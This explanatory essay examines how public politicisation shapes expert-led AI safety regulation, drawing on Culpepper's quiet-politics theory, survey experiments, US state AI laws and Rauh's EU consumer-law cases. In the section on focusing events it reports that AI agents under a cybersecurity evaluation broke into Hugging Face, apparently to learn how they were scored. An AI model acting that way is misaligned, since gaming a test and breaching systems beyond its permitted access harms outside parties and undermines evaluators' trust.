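# How public politicisation changes what expert-led AI safety regulation can achieve

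## What politicisation is and what expert-led AI safety regulation depends on

AI safety regulation is the set of rules governments use to try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, such as help with building a biological weapon, large-scale hacking, or a system acting outside its operators' control. In much of this regulation, elected politicians set a general aim in law, and unelected specialists decide what that aim requires of a given company or model. Political scientists call this expert-led, or technocratic, regulation. Central banks and medicines agencies are older examples.

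The design took shape while few people outside companies, ministries and research institutes followed the subject. The specialists' working conditions change once parties, campaigners and newspapers take an interest. This change is called politicisation, the growth of public conflict over an issue. It can lead to a rule that industry lobbyists would otherwise have blocked. It can also leave the specialists with a rule they cannot sensibly apply, or take the decision away from them.

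### Politicisation and its neighbours

In everyday use, "politicisation" is mostly a complaint. In *Rethinking Politicisation*, Palonen, Wiesner and colleagues (2019) report almost 700 uses of the word in the British House of Commons between 1972 and 2005, the majority of them disapproving. The Conservative John Biffen apologised for using the "ugly word". The broad scholarly meaning is neutral. To politicise something is to make it a subject of political action when it was not one before.

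Research on the European Union, where Pieter de Wilde, Michael Zürn and Christian Rauh did much of the groundwork, divides politicisation into three measurable components. *Salience* is how visible and important an issue is to the wider public. *Polarisation* is how far opinions on it diverge, and when they diverge by party, this is called partisan polarisation. *Mobilisation* is the entry of new actors, such as parties, campaigns and protesters, into a dispute that previously involved only officials and lobbyists.

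A policy can be unpopular without being politicised. If a share *p* of survey respondents answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance of the answers, a standard measure of spread, is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is 0.09 if 90 per cent oppose a policy and 0.25, the highest possible value, if the public splits in half. A policy that almost everyone dislikes therefore scores low on polarisation, and if nobody reads or campaigns about it, it scores low on the other two components as well. Politicisation also doesn't require hostility to regulation, because people who demand stricter rules add to the conflict just as much as people who want none.

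Scholars of public administration also use "politicisation" to mean political interference in the civil service. *Bridging the Archipelago* (Belloir, Shaw and Van Den Berg, 2025) describes three forms of it: ministers choose officials for their politics instead of their merit, officials shape their own work to suit the government, or ministerial advisers bend officials' advice. One of its cases is the Dutch Ministry of Finance, where, according to press reports in 2019, civil servants edited and scrapped findings of an independent inquiry into childcare subsidies. This kind of interference can happen in an agency the public has never heard of, and a fierce public argument about AI doesn't always lead to it.

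Governments sometimes try to depoliticise an issue. *EU Actors Under Pressure*, by Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, describes strategies that aim to make a conflict less visible and less polarising. A common one is to hand the decision to experts.

### Measuring it

Rauh combines the three components into a single index for the six founding states of the European Union. Salience comes from the monthly share of articles with the EU in the headline, in one leading newspaper per country. Polarisation comes from the spread of survey answers about the country's EU membership, and mobilisation from monthly counts of protest events. Because these quantities have different units, the index first standardises each one: it subtracts the component's average over the whole period and divides by its standard deviation, roughly its typical distance from that average. A score of 1.0 then means one standard deviation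 above the component's own norm, and a score of 0 means an ordinary month. The last step is addition:

politicisation = salience + polarisation + mobilisation

Adding the components of politicisation into a single score hides which of them are high. Two hypothetical cases could get the same score for different reasons. In the first, a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the press covers it for weeks and patients' groups organise, but opinion is no more divided than usual. In the second, a bill on AI testing gets modest coverage, but voters are sharply split over it.

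| Invented case | Salience | Polarisation | Mobilisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concern | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Divided public | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

A government has good reason to pass legislation and little to fear from doing so when public concern is broad, but if the public is divided, whatever it passes will anger a large part of the electorate. An analyst who saw only the totals would expect the same politics in both cases, and so needs to examine the components separately. The polarisation component still needs careful interpretation, because a score of 0 means average division, which may already be considerable.

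Other formulas rank the two cases differently. Grande and Hutter (2015), in *Authority transfer or membership conflict?*, multiply instead of adding:

politicisation = salience × (actor expansion + polarisation)

Actor expansion corresponds roughly to mobilisation. Salience multiplies the other two terms because an issue absent from public debate can hardly count as politicised, however bitterly the few people involved disagree. With the same numbers, now read as amounts above a true zero, broad concern scores 2.0 × (1.0 + 0) = 2.0 and the divided public scores 0.5 × (0.5 + 2.0) = 1.25. Multiplying Rauh's standardised scores would be a mistake, because two below-average scores are both negative and their product is positive. Dür, Hamilton and De Bièvre, in *Reacting to the politicization of trade policy*, are stricter and require both high salience and high contestation. By that test, broad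 concern does not count as politicisation, and the divided public is a doubtful case because its salience is modest.

### Why governments leave decisions to experts

Expert-led regulation depends on delegation, which Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, define as a decision in public law that moves policymaking authority from elected politicians and the offices they manage directly to a body that is neither elected nor directly managed by them. They list four common motives for delegating: to make promises believable, to obtain technical knowledge, to make rules more efficiently, and to avoid blame for unpopular choices.

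Technical knowledge is the obvious reason to delegate to expert regulators, but Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, doubts that it explains much by itself. Legislators write very detailed tax law when they want to, and they can hire experts. Majone puts more weight on the difficulty of making long-term commitments. Elections come every few years, so politicians gain little from policies whose benefits come later, and no majority can bind its successor. For example, once a privatised water company has laid its pipes, it cannot move them elsewhere, and a government seeking votes may hold prices below cost. Companies that foresee this will not invest. A promise of steady treatment is easier for companies to believe when the regulator is outside the minister's day-to-day control.

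Studies of real regulators fit this account reasonably well. Elgie and McMenamin (2005) found that the independence of French regulatory authorities varied with policy complexity and with the need for credible commitment in areas where markets were opening. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005), which compares 17 countries and 7 sectors, adds that governments also act out of self-interest: when they fear losing office, they use independent agencies to protect their policies from the next coalition.

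AI safety has the same timing problem. Companies bear the cost of a testing rule immediately, but the accident it prevents might not have happened until years later, under a different government.

Alesina and Tabellini (2004), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, formally model whether officials or politicians should make policy. In the model, a policy's result is the sum of the policymaker's ability and effort, and the public sees only the result. Officials work hard to look able to future employers, and politicians to win re-election. The more ability varies from person to person, the less a little extra effort changes a politician's chance of re-election, so officials are better suited to tasks that depend on technical ability. Officials also do better where policy must stay consistent over time, or where small but powerful interests have much at stake. Politicians do better where public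 preferences are unsettled and where a policy creates losers who need compensation. AI safety partly suits officials, because it is technical, needs consistent policy, and concerns a few rich companies. But it also partly suits politicians, because the public has not settled what it wants from AI, and a rule that delays a useful system creates losers.

Politicians choose how much the experts may decide. Thatcher and Stone Sweet define this "zone of discretion" as the powers that politicians grant minus the controls they keep, such as the ability to overturn a decision. Politicians lose the benefit of the experts' knowledge if the zone is too small, but the experts may pursue their own aims if it is too large.

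### The objection from democracy

Experts make value choices as well as technical ones, even though they are unelected. A biologist can estimate how much a model raises the chance that an amateur produces a dangerous pathogen. But training in biology gives no special authority to decide whether a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand is acceptable, given the model's benefits.

The objection is stronger in AI than in older fields because AI lacks settled standards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no authoritative and universally accepted thresholds for severe risk from frontier models, the most capable ones, although the AI Seoul Summit of 2024 made them a goal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists defining acceptable risk as an unsolved problem and includes the affected public among those who should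 help solve it. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), risk estimates are subjective and depend on who makes them and in what culture. It cites a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects on democratic grounds to AI technologists seeking to set the tolerable level of risk by themselves. In the United States, thresholds for safety-critical systems largely came out of deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. The paper criticises industry, but part of its objection also applies to public agencies, because an official with a wide mandate and no agreed threshold is making policy decisions and presenting them as measurement.

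Majone's answer is to keep regulators independent and improve how they account for their decisions, since closer political control would destroy the reason for having them. Majone (2000) extends the argument to the European Commission, whose growing politicisation threatens the credibility of its commitments, and recommends delegating more to independent European agencies. Majone's argument is a good reply to the charge that regulators escape scrutiny. It is a weaker reply to the charge that the wrong people are making the decisions, because an agency can give excellent public reasons for a level of risk that most voters would reject.

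### What an AI safety regulator does and needs

A regulator's work has four main parts. It sets thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which extra duties begin. It tests models, preferably before release. It reviews the documents in which companies explain how they manage the dangers. If safeguards fall short, it orders the company to fix them, delay the release or withdraw the model.

Expert-led regulation needs a legal basis and resources. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest marks to a body with a specific mandate, statutory independence, and powers to make rules, investigate and enforce, and it separately assesses funding, staff and expertise. The regulator also needs discretion within its mandate so that it isn't limited to what legislators knew when they passed the law. Testers need access to companies to see more than a customer can.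 They also need time, because a test that begins a few days before launch will find only the faults that show up quickly.

The main existing bodies vary widely in how much they have of these things. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that began as the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models and studies their risks.

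The British institute has little legal power. Ministers created it without legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that it cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release. Companies can stop cooperating at any time. Still, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says the institute had deeper access to models before release than any other independent body had achieved by then, and attributes this to the laboratories' trust. But close collaboration creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, and it reduces willingness to enforce more strictly.

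The EU has an AI law but too few people to enforce it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether the AI Office has enough expertise to govern agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and finds the division of work between its two enforcing units unclear. METR, a private organisation whose evaluations focus almost entirely on such systems, alone employed 30 people. One proposal would expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 full-time staff.

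### Five outcomes

A public fight over a safety rule can change five separate things, so describing the rule as stronger or weaker afterwards is too coarse. *Adoption* is whether the rule passes at all. *Strength* is how much it requires of the companies it covers. *Discretion* is how much the regulator can decide for itself within its legal mandate, and *fit to risk* is how closely the rule addresses the danger it is supposed to reduce. *Durability* is whether the rule and its regulator survive later elections, lobbying and loss of attention. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades governments partly on whether they have a permanent body and a public budget, both of which presumably help with durability.

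These can move in opposite directions. Imagine that a gang uses an AI model to empty thousands of pensioners' bank accounts, and the story stays in the news for a month. Parliament passes a bill that had sat in committee for two years, with heavy fines, so adoption and strength both rise. To look decisive, members write into the statute that any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power needs a licence. The regulator may not change this threshold, so its discretion shrinks. Two years later, developers obtain the same abilities with less computing power, and some of the most dangerous models fall below the threshold. The law's fit to risk has fallen, although its fines are just as heavy. If the vote split along party lines, the next majority may repeal the law.

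## How public attention weakens industry's control over the rules

A safety bill can sit in committee for years even though most voters would support it, and then pass within weeks of a scandal. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains such reversals with his theory of "quiet politics", according to which companies have the most influence over the rules that get the least public attention.

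### Quiet politics

The theory starts from the public's limited attention. Culpepper's *Quiet politics* (2011) defines salience as how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues, and most business regulation has low salience. Few people care as much about the rules for company takeovers, or for testing AI models, as they do about wages and hospitals.

Legislators must still write those rules, and they know far less about the industry than its managers do. They therefore ask the managers, and so do the reporters who might otherwise check the answers. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, attributes companies' influence to this deference and to their lobbying capacity rather than to campaign donations. A legislator who adopts the industry's preferred text loses no votes over it, because voters have never heard of the rule.

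When salience rises, voting for the industry becomes riskier for the same legislator, because an opponent can bring up the vote in the next campaign. Unions, consumer groups and other parties also enter the dispute with their own demands. The company still knows more than anyone else about its products, but the legislator now has a reason to doubt or override its advice. Culpepper (2012) writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

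Public attention weakened business's control over the rules on executive pay in Switzerland. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned how much managers could earn even when their companies failed. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat" salaries in 2006, and it passed in 2013 with 67.9 per cent of the vote, despite opposition from business (Morgan and Ibsen, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, 2021). Industry can also regain influence when public attention fades. When American farmers lost political power in the early twentieth century and railway regulation dropped out of public view, the federal railway regulator turned to the railways for support. According to *Contemporary Regulatory Policy* (Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist, 2006), the result was a 1920 law that required the regulator to set minimum rates high enough to keep the industry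 profitable.

AI fits the theory's starting conditions well. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a warning of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States, where government salaries cannot compete with private ones. It also cautions that the expertise firms offer regulators is mixed with self-interest. A legislator who wants to know what a dangerous-capability test costs or how long it takes will probably end up asking a company that would have to run it.

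But business sometimes wins in public too. Swiss companies defeated a proposed inheritance tax in a popular vote by warning that it would drive away investment. German banks deliberately drew public attention to EU rules on how much capital they had to hold. They persuaded smaller firms and unions that stricter rules would make credit scarce, and the EU loosened the rules. In both cases companies presented their own interest as everybody's. AI companies can make a similar argument by warning that strict rules will send research abroad or give China the lead.

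Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepts that companies have learned to fight political battles that attract public attention, but adds that they do so best when united. After the financial crisis, the British government made clear that it would impose structural reforms on large banks, and each bank then began to pursue its own interests. AI developers disagree about regulation more openly than the banks did, which gives legislators some room to play them off against each other.

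Low public attention can also favour regulators over companies. In *Silent Regulators and Noisy Firms*, Onoda and Benoit studied medicines regulation in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, where agencies can know more than the firms they regulate. This gives firms a reason to draw public attention to an issue, while agencies prefer to keep attention low. Agencies that had resisted business influence in private became more vulnerable to political intervention once companies made the dispute public. Few AI regulators know more than the companies yet. If a testing body gained that advantage, companies would have a new reason to seek publicity.

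### Why companies can lose the vote and keep the details

Public attention can force a legislature to act without determining the content of the law. The political scientist William Gormley distinguishes four patterns of regulatory politics, one for each combination of high or low salience and high or low technical complexity.

| | Technically simple | Technically complex |
|---|---|---|
| Few people follow it | Street-level politics: front-line officials settle matters case by case | Board room politics: companies and specialists settle matters among themselves |
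| Many people follow it | Hearing room politics: citizens' groups, journalists and politicians argue it out | Operating room politics: politicians demand action, and specialists control much of the content |

Whether a chatbot may present itself to patients as a doctor can be debated in a public hearing, because anyone can understand the question and have a view. But if the public demands protection against AI-assisted biological weapons, legislators can require companies to test for the danger, and somebody must then decide which laboratory tasks to use, how much help counts as dangerous, and whether a refusal to answer shows that a model is safe or only masks what it can do. The general public can't answer those questions. If the government lacks its own specialists, the companies will answer them, and the law's strength will depend on definitions that few of its supporters ever read.

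Gormley (1983), in *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, looked at who could speak against an industry in such proceedings. He distinguished grass-roots advocates, who are citizens' groups, from proxy advocates, who are public officials representing consumers, such as an attorney general. He expected citizens' groups to be effective when an issue was technically simple. Proxy advocates can hire engineers and lawyers. Gormley, in *Alternative Perspectives on Intergovernmental Relations*, reports that the two kinds of advocate were very active in three-quarters of American states, but effective only in some areas.

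Public anger also doesn't create a competent opposition by itself. *The Interest Ecology of Finance*, by Pagliari and Young, finds that organised dissent from groups outside business was weak and disjointed in financial regulation, even though the global financial crisis had some effect on it. Business has a further advantage when American agencies write detailed rules. *Policy Influence* finds that lobbying coalitions do better when they recruit more members of Congress, and that those members side disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public-interest groups run most of the public pressure campaigns. Public attention should therefore do more to get rules adopted than to make them strong or suited to the risk, unless somebody with technical knowledge is working for the public when the drafting begins.

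### What scandal coverage does to opinion

The theory of quiet politics assumes that news can make voters care about a dull subject. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) tested this assumption with a survey experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The experiment used the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users.

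The researchers first surveyed people's views and backgrounds in March 2023. Ten days later, they invited the same people back and randomly assigned each one an article. One group read about the scandal in an article based on real press reports from their own country. The control group read a neutral article about an ordinary company, such as the American retailer Office Depot. In all, 3,986 people completed both rounds.

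Support for regulation was the average of people's answers to four questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5. One question asked whether they would accept fewer inventions in exchange for stricter rules. The scandal article raised support in every country, by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. It had a larger effect on salience (how important people said the issue was to them personally), which rose by 0.44 points on average and by up to 0.55 in the United States and France. The article shifted views about as much on the right as on the left. Among centrists and conservatives who read it, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 per cent in the first wave to 50 per cent in the second. Among progressives, it rose from 53 to 63 per cent. These percentages compare the same readers before and after the article, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons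 with the control group.

Anger seems to have been the main channel. Readers of the scandal article scored 1.58 points higher on anger than the control group, and each further point of anger went with 0.144 more points of support and 0.194 more points of salience. Multiplying the two steps gives the part of the effect that passes through anger:

- support: 1.58 × 0.144 ≈ 0.23
- salience: 1.58 × 0.194 ≈ 0.31

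Culpepper and colleagues report that anger accounted for more than 99 per cent of the effect. For salience, their coefficients suggest a smaller share, about 70 per cent (0.31 of 0.44). They randomised who read the article, not who became angry, so another reaction that accompanied the anger, such as a loss of trust, may explain part of the effect. They did rule out the possibility that scandals only stir up people who are already furious, since the article moved people with little prior anger at technology firms by 0.316 points and people with a lot of it by 0.125.

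This is good evidence that coverage can shift opinion across party lines, but it comes from one scandal at a well-known company. The article also mentioned that Facebook's parent company had escaped legal liability, which may itself have angered readers. The second wave recorded opinions after a single reading, so the study does not show whether they lasted. People's stated willingness to act on technology policy, such as by protesting or contacting a representative, rose clearly in Germany and the United States but not in France or the United Kingdom.

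### From scandal to statute

Culpepper and Taeku Lee extend the argument from opinion to legislation in their 2026 book *Billionaire Backlash*, which draws on nearly 70,000 survey respondents and case studies. Discussing the book with Grossmann in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026), they describe scandals as brief opportunities that somebody has to use. In 2010, Senator Carl Levin used one by reading out internal emails from the bank Goldman Sachs at a televised hearing. In the emails, staff disparaged investments they were selling to clients. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill. They disliked it as much as before, but gave way within days because nobody wanted to defend Goldman Sachs on television.

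Timing helped public anger strengthen privacy law in Europe. Lobbyists were weakening the EU's data protection bill through amendments when Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how closely technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence. The European Parliament already had the bill, so its members could respond to the anger by strengthening the text again. Officials in the Obama administration were still discussing privacy at that point. By the time they had a proposal, the anger had passed, and consultation with the companies turned the proposal into a plan for self-regulation that never became law.

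In California a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, was already collecting signatures for a ballot measure on privacy when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. State legislators expected the measure to pass and in 2018 hurried through their own law, which they could amend later. Companies immediately began to weaken it. In 2020 Mactaggart put a stricter measure on the ballot, which legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and it passed with about 56 per cent of the vote. The companies then turned to states where fewer people were paying attention. In Virginia, according to Culpepper, Amazon wrote a privacy bill that a legislator copied and introduced, and it passed.

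One of the failed cases in the book shows that people can agree on who did wrong in a scandal and still disagree about the remedy. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Republicans and Democrats agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed fraud. But left-leaning outlets blamed missing regulation, while right-leaning outlets blamed a dishonest man who gave money to Democrats, and their audiences drew different conclusions about what to do.

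Lee concedes that the average effect on policy across all corporate scandals might be small. He and Culpepper study what is possible more than what is probable, so an AI campaigner cannot use their book to estimate how likely the next scandal is to produce a law. Karpf, a media scholar who admires the book, worries that billionaires have been buying the news organisations needed to publicise scandals. Karpf points to the Ellison family's purchase of CBS, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Jeff Bezos's control of the *Washington Post*'s editorial positions. The objection has some force for AI, since Musk also owns an AI developer.

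### Support without mobilisation

An experiment on AI itself gives a less encouraging picture. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out why parties had shown so little interest in AI when voters seemed worried about it. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, which was optimistic (more productivity and new jobs), pessimistic (fewer and worse jobs) or balanced. A control group read no statement. Everyone then answered policy questions and could choose one of three Change.org petitions to support.

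In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. But the wish for intervention didn't become a clear demand for any particular policy. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education.

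The abstract's claim that politicising AI reduces political mobilisation is broader than the results support. Willingness to sign a petition, 45 per cent in the control group, fell by 3 points after the optimistic statement and by 3.5 after the balanced one. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect, which is discouraging for campaigners who hope that alarm alone will mobilise people but doesn't show that alarm backfires.

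Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did, a gap much larger than any of these effects. The survey company allowed the link only on the final screen, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Even so, the gap suggests that the intentions Culpepper and colleagues recorded after the Facebook article may overstate how many people would act. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

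The two experiments are compatible, because a scandal involves a wrongdoer and a broken norm, whereas a politician's forecast about jobs involves neither. The American, German and Italian respondents never read about a catastrophe or a company that had hidden a danger. The survey also measured opinion in late 2024. By the midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both American parties were campaigning on job losses, data centres and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale.

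### American AI laws as a test

California's SB 1047 looks at first like a counterexample. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to independent audits. It attracted far more publicity than most state bills. Hollywood actors and Elon Musk supported it, while prominent members of Congress, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments, including one that narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

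The veto does not necessarily refute Culpepper's theory, which concerns the average voter. The technology press can cover a dispute heavily even if few Californians would remember it at an election, and Newsom may have judged that a veto would do him little political harm. But unless somebody measures salience beforehand, this defence could be used to excuse almost any defeat. Gormley's distinction is more helpful, because Newsom's stated objection was technical. It concerned which models are dangerous, and on that question the companies and their experts had more authority than the bill's famous supporters.

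Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It drops the earlier bill's requirements for independent audits and a shutdown capability. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

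Both states' bills became law, but in a weaker form. This is what one would expect if politicians feel pressure to act while specialists and companies shape the content. The sequence of events is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that weaker bills are easier to pass with or without public attention.

The fight in Congress over state AI laws had a clearer result. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in President Trump's tax and spending bill, and later tied it to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. AI firms wanted the moratorium, and a provision in a huge budget bill can easily go unnoticed. But state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors objected publicly, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In April, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues had found in *Poll finds bipartisan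 agreement on a key issue* that 58 per cent of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI, including 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

The vote does not clearly show that public opinion defeated the industry, because the poll measured what people wanted and not whether they were following the issue. The visible opponents were officials defending the powers of their states. Some of them, especially the attorneys general, were proxy advocates in Gormley's sense, with legal staff and a direct interest in the outcome. Public opinion probably made their position safe to take, but it is harder to show that it was the reason they took it.

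Supporters of a federal override tried again late in 2025, when congressional leaders considered attaching one to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order could not repeal the state laws by itself, but it moved the dispute from a recorded vote, for which senators must answer to voters, to litigation and grant conditions, which few people follow. A year later, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that none of the three major federal proposals on frontier AI would have overridden stronger state laws.

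In older work on telecommunications, Gormley argued that the case for replacing state rules with a federal one is weaker when the facts are uncertain and stronger when people agree on the values at stake. Gormley also argued that large companies can cope with differing rules better than small ones. Nobody yet knows which safety rules work for frontier models, and the companies that build them are among the richest in the world. Both points weaken the case for the override and favour leaving states some room to set their own rules.

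### A bill drafted in private

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws, let outside evaluators work without a licence, and allowed the government to block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026).

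Circulating a ready-made text is a clear example of quiet politics, since a busy legislator saves months of work by starting from a company's draft. Amazon's Virginia bill had become law this way. Because Anthropic published its draft, critics could object while the text could still change, and within days the company promised to rewrite one clause. The critics who read the draft closely were specialists, however, and their objections concerned court standards and licensing. There is little sign that the average voter noticed. Scrutiny from a small, expert audience was enough to win the promise, although the company would still write the new clause itself.

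Anthropic also presents itself as a supporter of regulation, so the case is less simple than a lobbyist trying to kill a bill. A company can sincerely want a safety law and still prefer the version that suits its own practices. Legislators without independent advice would have trouble telling these motives apart.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a focusing event

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated independently and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The break-in has most of the features of a focusing event, a sudden event that puts an issue on the public agenda, because it was unexpected, it harmed an outsider, and a well-known company was responsible. It differs from the Facebook scandal in that few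 people could feel personally wronged, and AI agents directly carried it out.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Other measures began before the attack and were not a response to it. Newsom had signed SB 53 and Hochul had signed the RAISE Act the year before, and the dispute over federal override was already a year old.

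The White House Accord of September and the federal bills of late 2026 are harder to attribute to the break-in, because other events that followed it may also have influenced them. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. The midterm campaign was also drawing voters' attention to AI, for reasons that had little to do with Hugging Face. Timing alone can't separate these influences. Evidence that legislators changed a particular clause because of the incident would be more persuasive, as European legislators did when they amended the privacy law after Snowden's disclosures.

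California is suing to hold OpenAI responsible after the fact, and the lawsuit creates no duty to test the next model. It also returns the dispute to Gormley's operating room, because the state will have to show what OpenAI could have foreseen about the behaviour of its agents. OpenAI's engineers know more about that than anyone arguing the case against the company.

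## How expert regulators respond when the public is watching

Legislators respond to public attention because they want to be re-elected. The officials who write technical rules are not elected, but politicians can take powers away from an unpopular regulator or refuse to give it new ones. Rauh, who devised the politicisation index, based a theory on this vulnerability and tested it on the European Commission, the EU's executive.

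### What a regulator gains from pleasing the public

The Commission is a demanding test of the theory, because voters do not elect it and it has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. The theory assumes that the Commission wants to keep its powers and, if possible, gain more. For decades it could do this by satisfying companies that traded across borders and the national governments that had given it those powers. Both mainly wanted an open European market. But the benefits of open markets arrive slowly and are hard to see, so they do little to win over a sceptical public. A rule that makes airlines compensate stranded passengers does this much better, because anyone who flies can see the benefit and only a few companies pay.

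Such a rule annoys the companies and sometimes the governments, so the Commission has reason to propose one only when the public is likely to notice. According to Rauh, this requires both public conflict over the EU in general and public attention to the particular issue. If nobody disputes the EU's powers, a scandal over dangerous toys poses little threat to officials whom voters cannot remove. If the EU is under attack but few people know that it is revising its rules on fireworks, stricter rules will earn the Commission no credit. Rauh calls an unelected body that behaves this way a "responsive technocracy".

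### Seventeen proposals

The study covers EU consumer law from 1999 to 2008. From 247 proposals for binding law, Rauh chose 17 with a broad legal scope, on contracts, product safety and food. To trace how officials drafted them, Rauh used internal documents, lobbyists' position papers and interviews with 41 Commission officials. Rauh also compared each proposal's main provisions with existing law and judged whether they gave consumers more rights, gave producers more freedom or changed nothing.

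Seven of the 17 cases fit the theory fully. In four of them (air passengers, consumer credit, food information and basic telecommunications services), the EU was highly politicised, newspapers were covering the issue, and the Commission proposed stronger consumer rights. In the other three (sales promotions, fireworks and food supplements), the EU was politicised but few people were following the issue, and the Commission loosened the rules. Six cases were unclear, and in two the Commission favoured consumers for reasons unrelated to politicisation or salience. This count leaves out two cases. A separate tally leaves out one: seven proposals favoured consumers, five favoured producers and four left the law as it was.

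Whether a case counts as highly politicised also depends on which years it is compared with. The food supplements proposal counts as highly politicised compared with earlier years. Oleart Perez-Seoane (2016), reviewing the book in which Rauh first set out the research, describes politicisation at the time as below the average for 1999 to 2008. Both descriptions can be true because politicisation was rising over the long run. But nobody knows what level is high enough to change officials' behaviour, which makes the comparison between cases rather weak.

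Officials changing position while they draft a single proposal is better evidence, because public attention rises or falls while the department, the industry and the existing law stay much the same.

### Airlines and toys

Newspapers had long complained about how airlines treated passengers, particularly about overbooking, which means selling more seats than a plane has. In the late 1990s the Commission's transport department responded with an information campaign, which it did not at first intend to lead to a law. The press praised the campaign, which also put pressure on the airlines. In May 2001 they signed a voluntary agreement that promised better service and less overbooking.

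Soon afterwards, reports of overloaded air traffic coincided with an unusually lively argument about the EU itself, over the ratification of the Nice Treaty, and with protests against globalisation that sometimes turned violent. Rauh recounts that the transport department, no longer satisfied with the airlines' promises, proposed a binding law that would, among other things, quadruple compensation for passengers affected by overbooking. The airlines objected openly. The argument about the EU was newer than the stories about bad service, which had been in the papers throughout and so cannot easily explain the timing.

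The existing Toy Safety Directive regulated lightly and let industry representatives work out the safety standards. The department for enterprise and industry, which was in charge of the revision, defended this approach through five years of drafting, partly because it was in a dispute over jurisdiction with the department for health and consumers.

In the summer of 2007, manufacturers recalled large numbers of toys, including Barbie dolls, in several EU countries. The EU was also in the news because governments were negotiating the Lisbon Treaty. The health and consumer department published its own data on toy recalls, and its commissioner gave speeches about them. One official later said that "people wanted to have immediate results". In the last months of drafting the 2008 proposal, the enterprise department gave way on points it had refused for years. The proposal required producers to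 anticipate every possible misuse of a toy, tightened the rules on chemicals, increased labelling requirements and applied the rival department's stricter product safety rules to toys.

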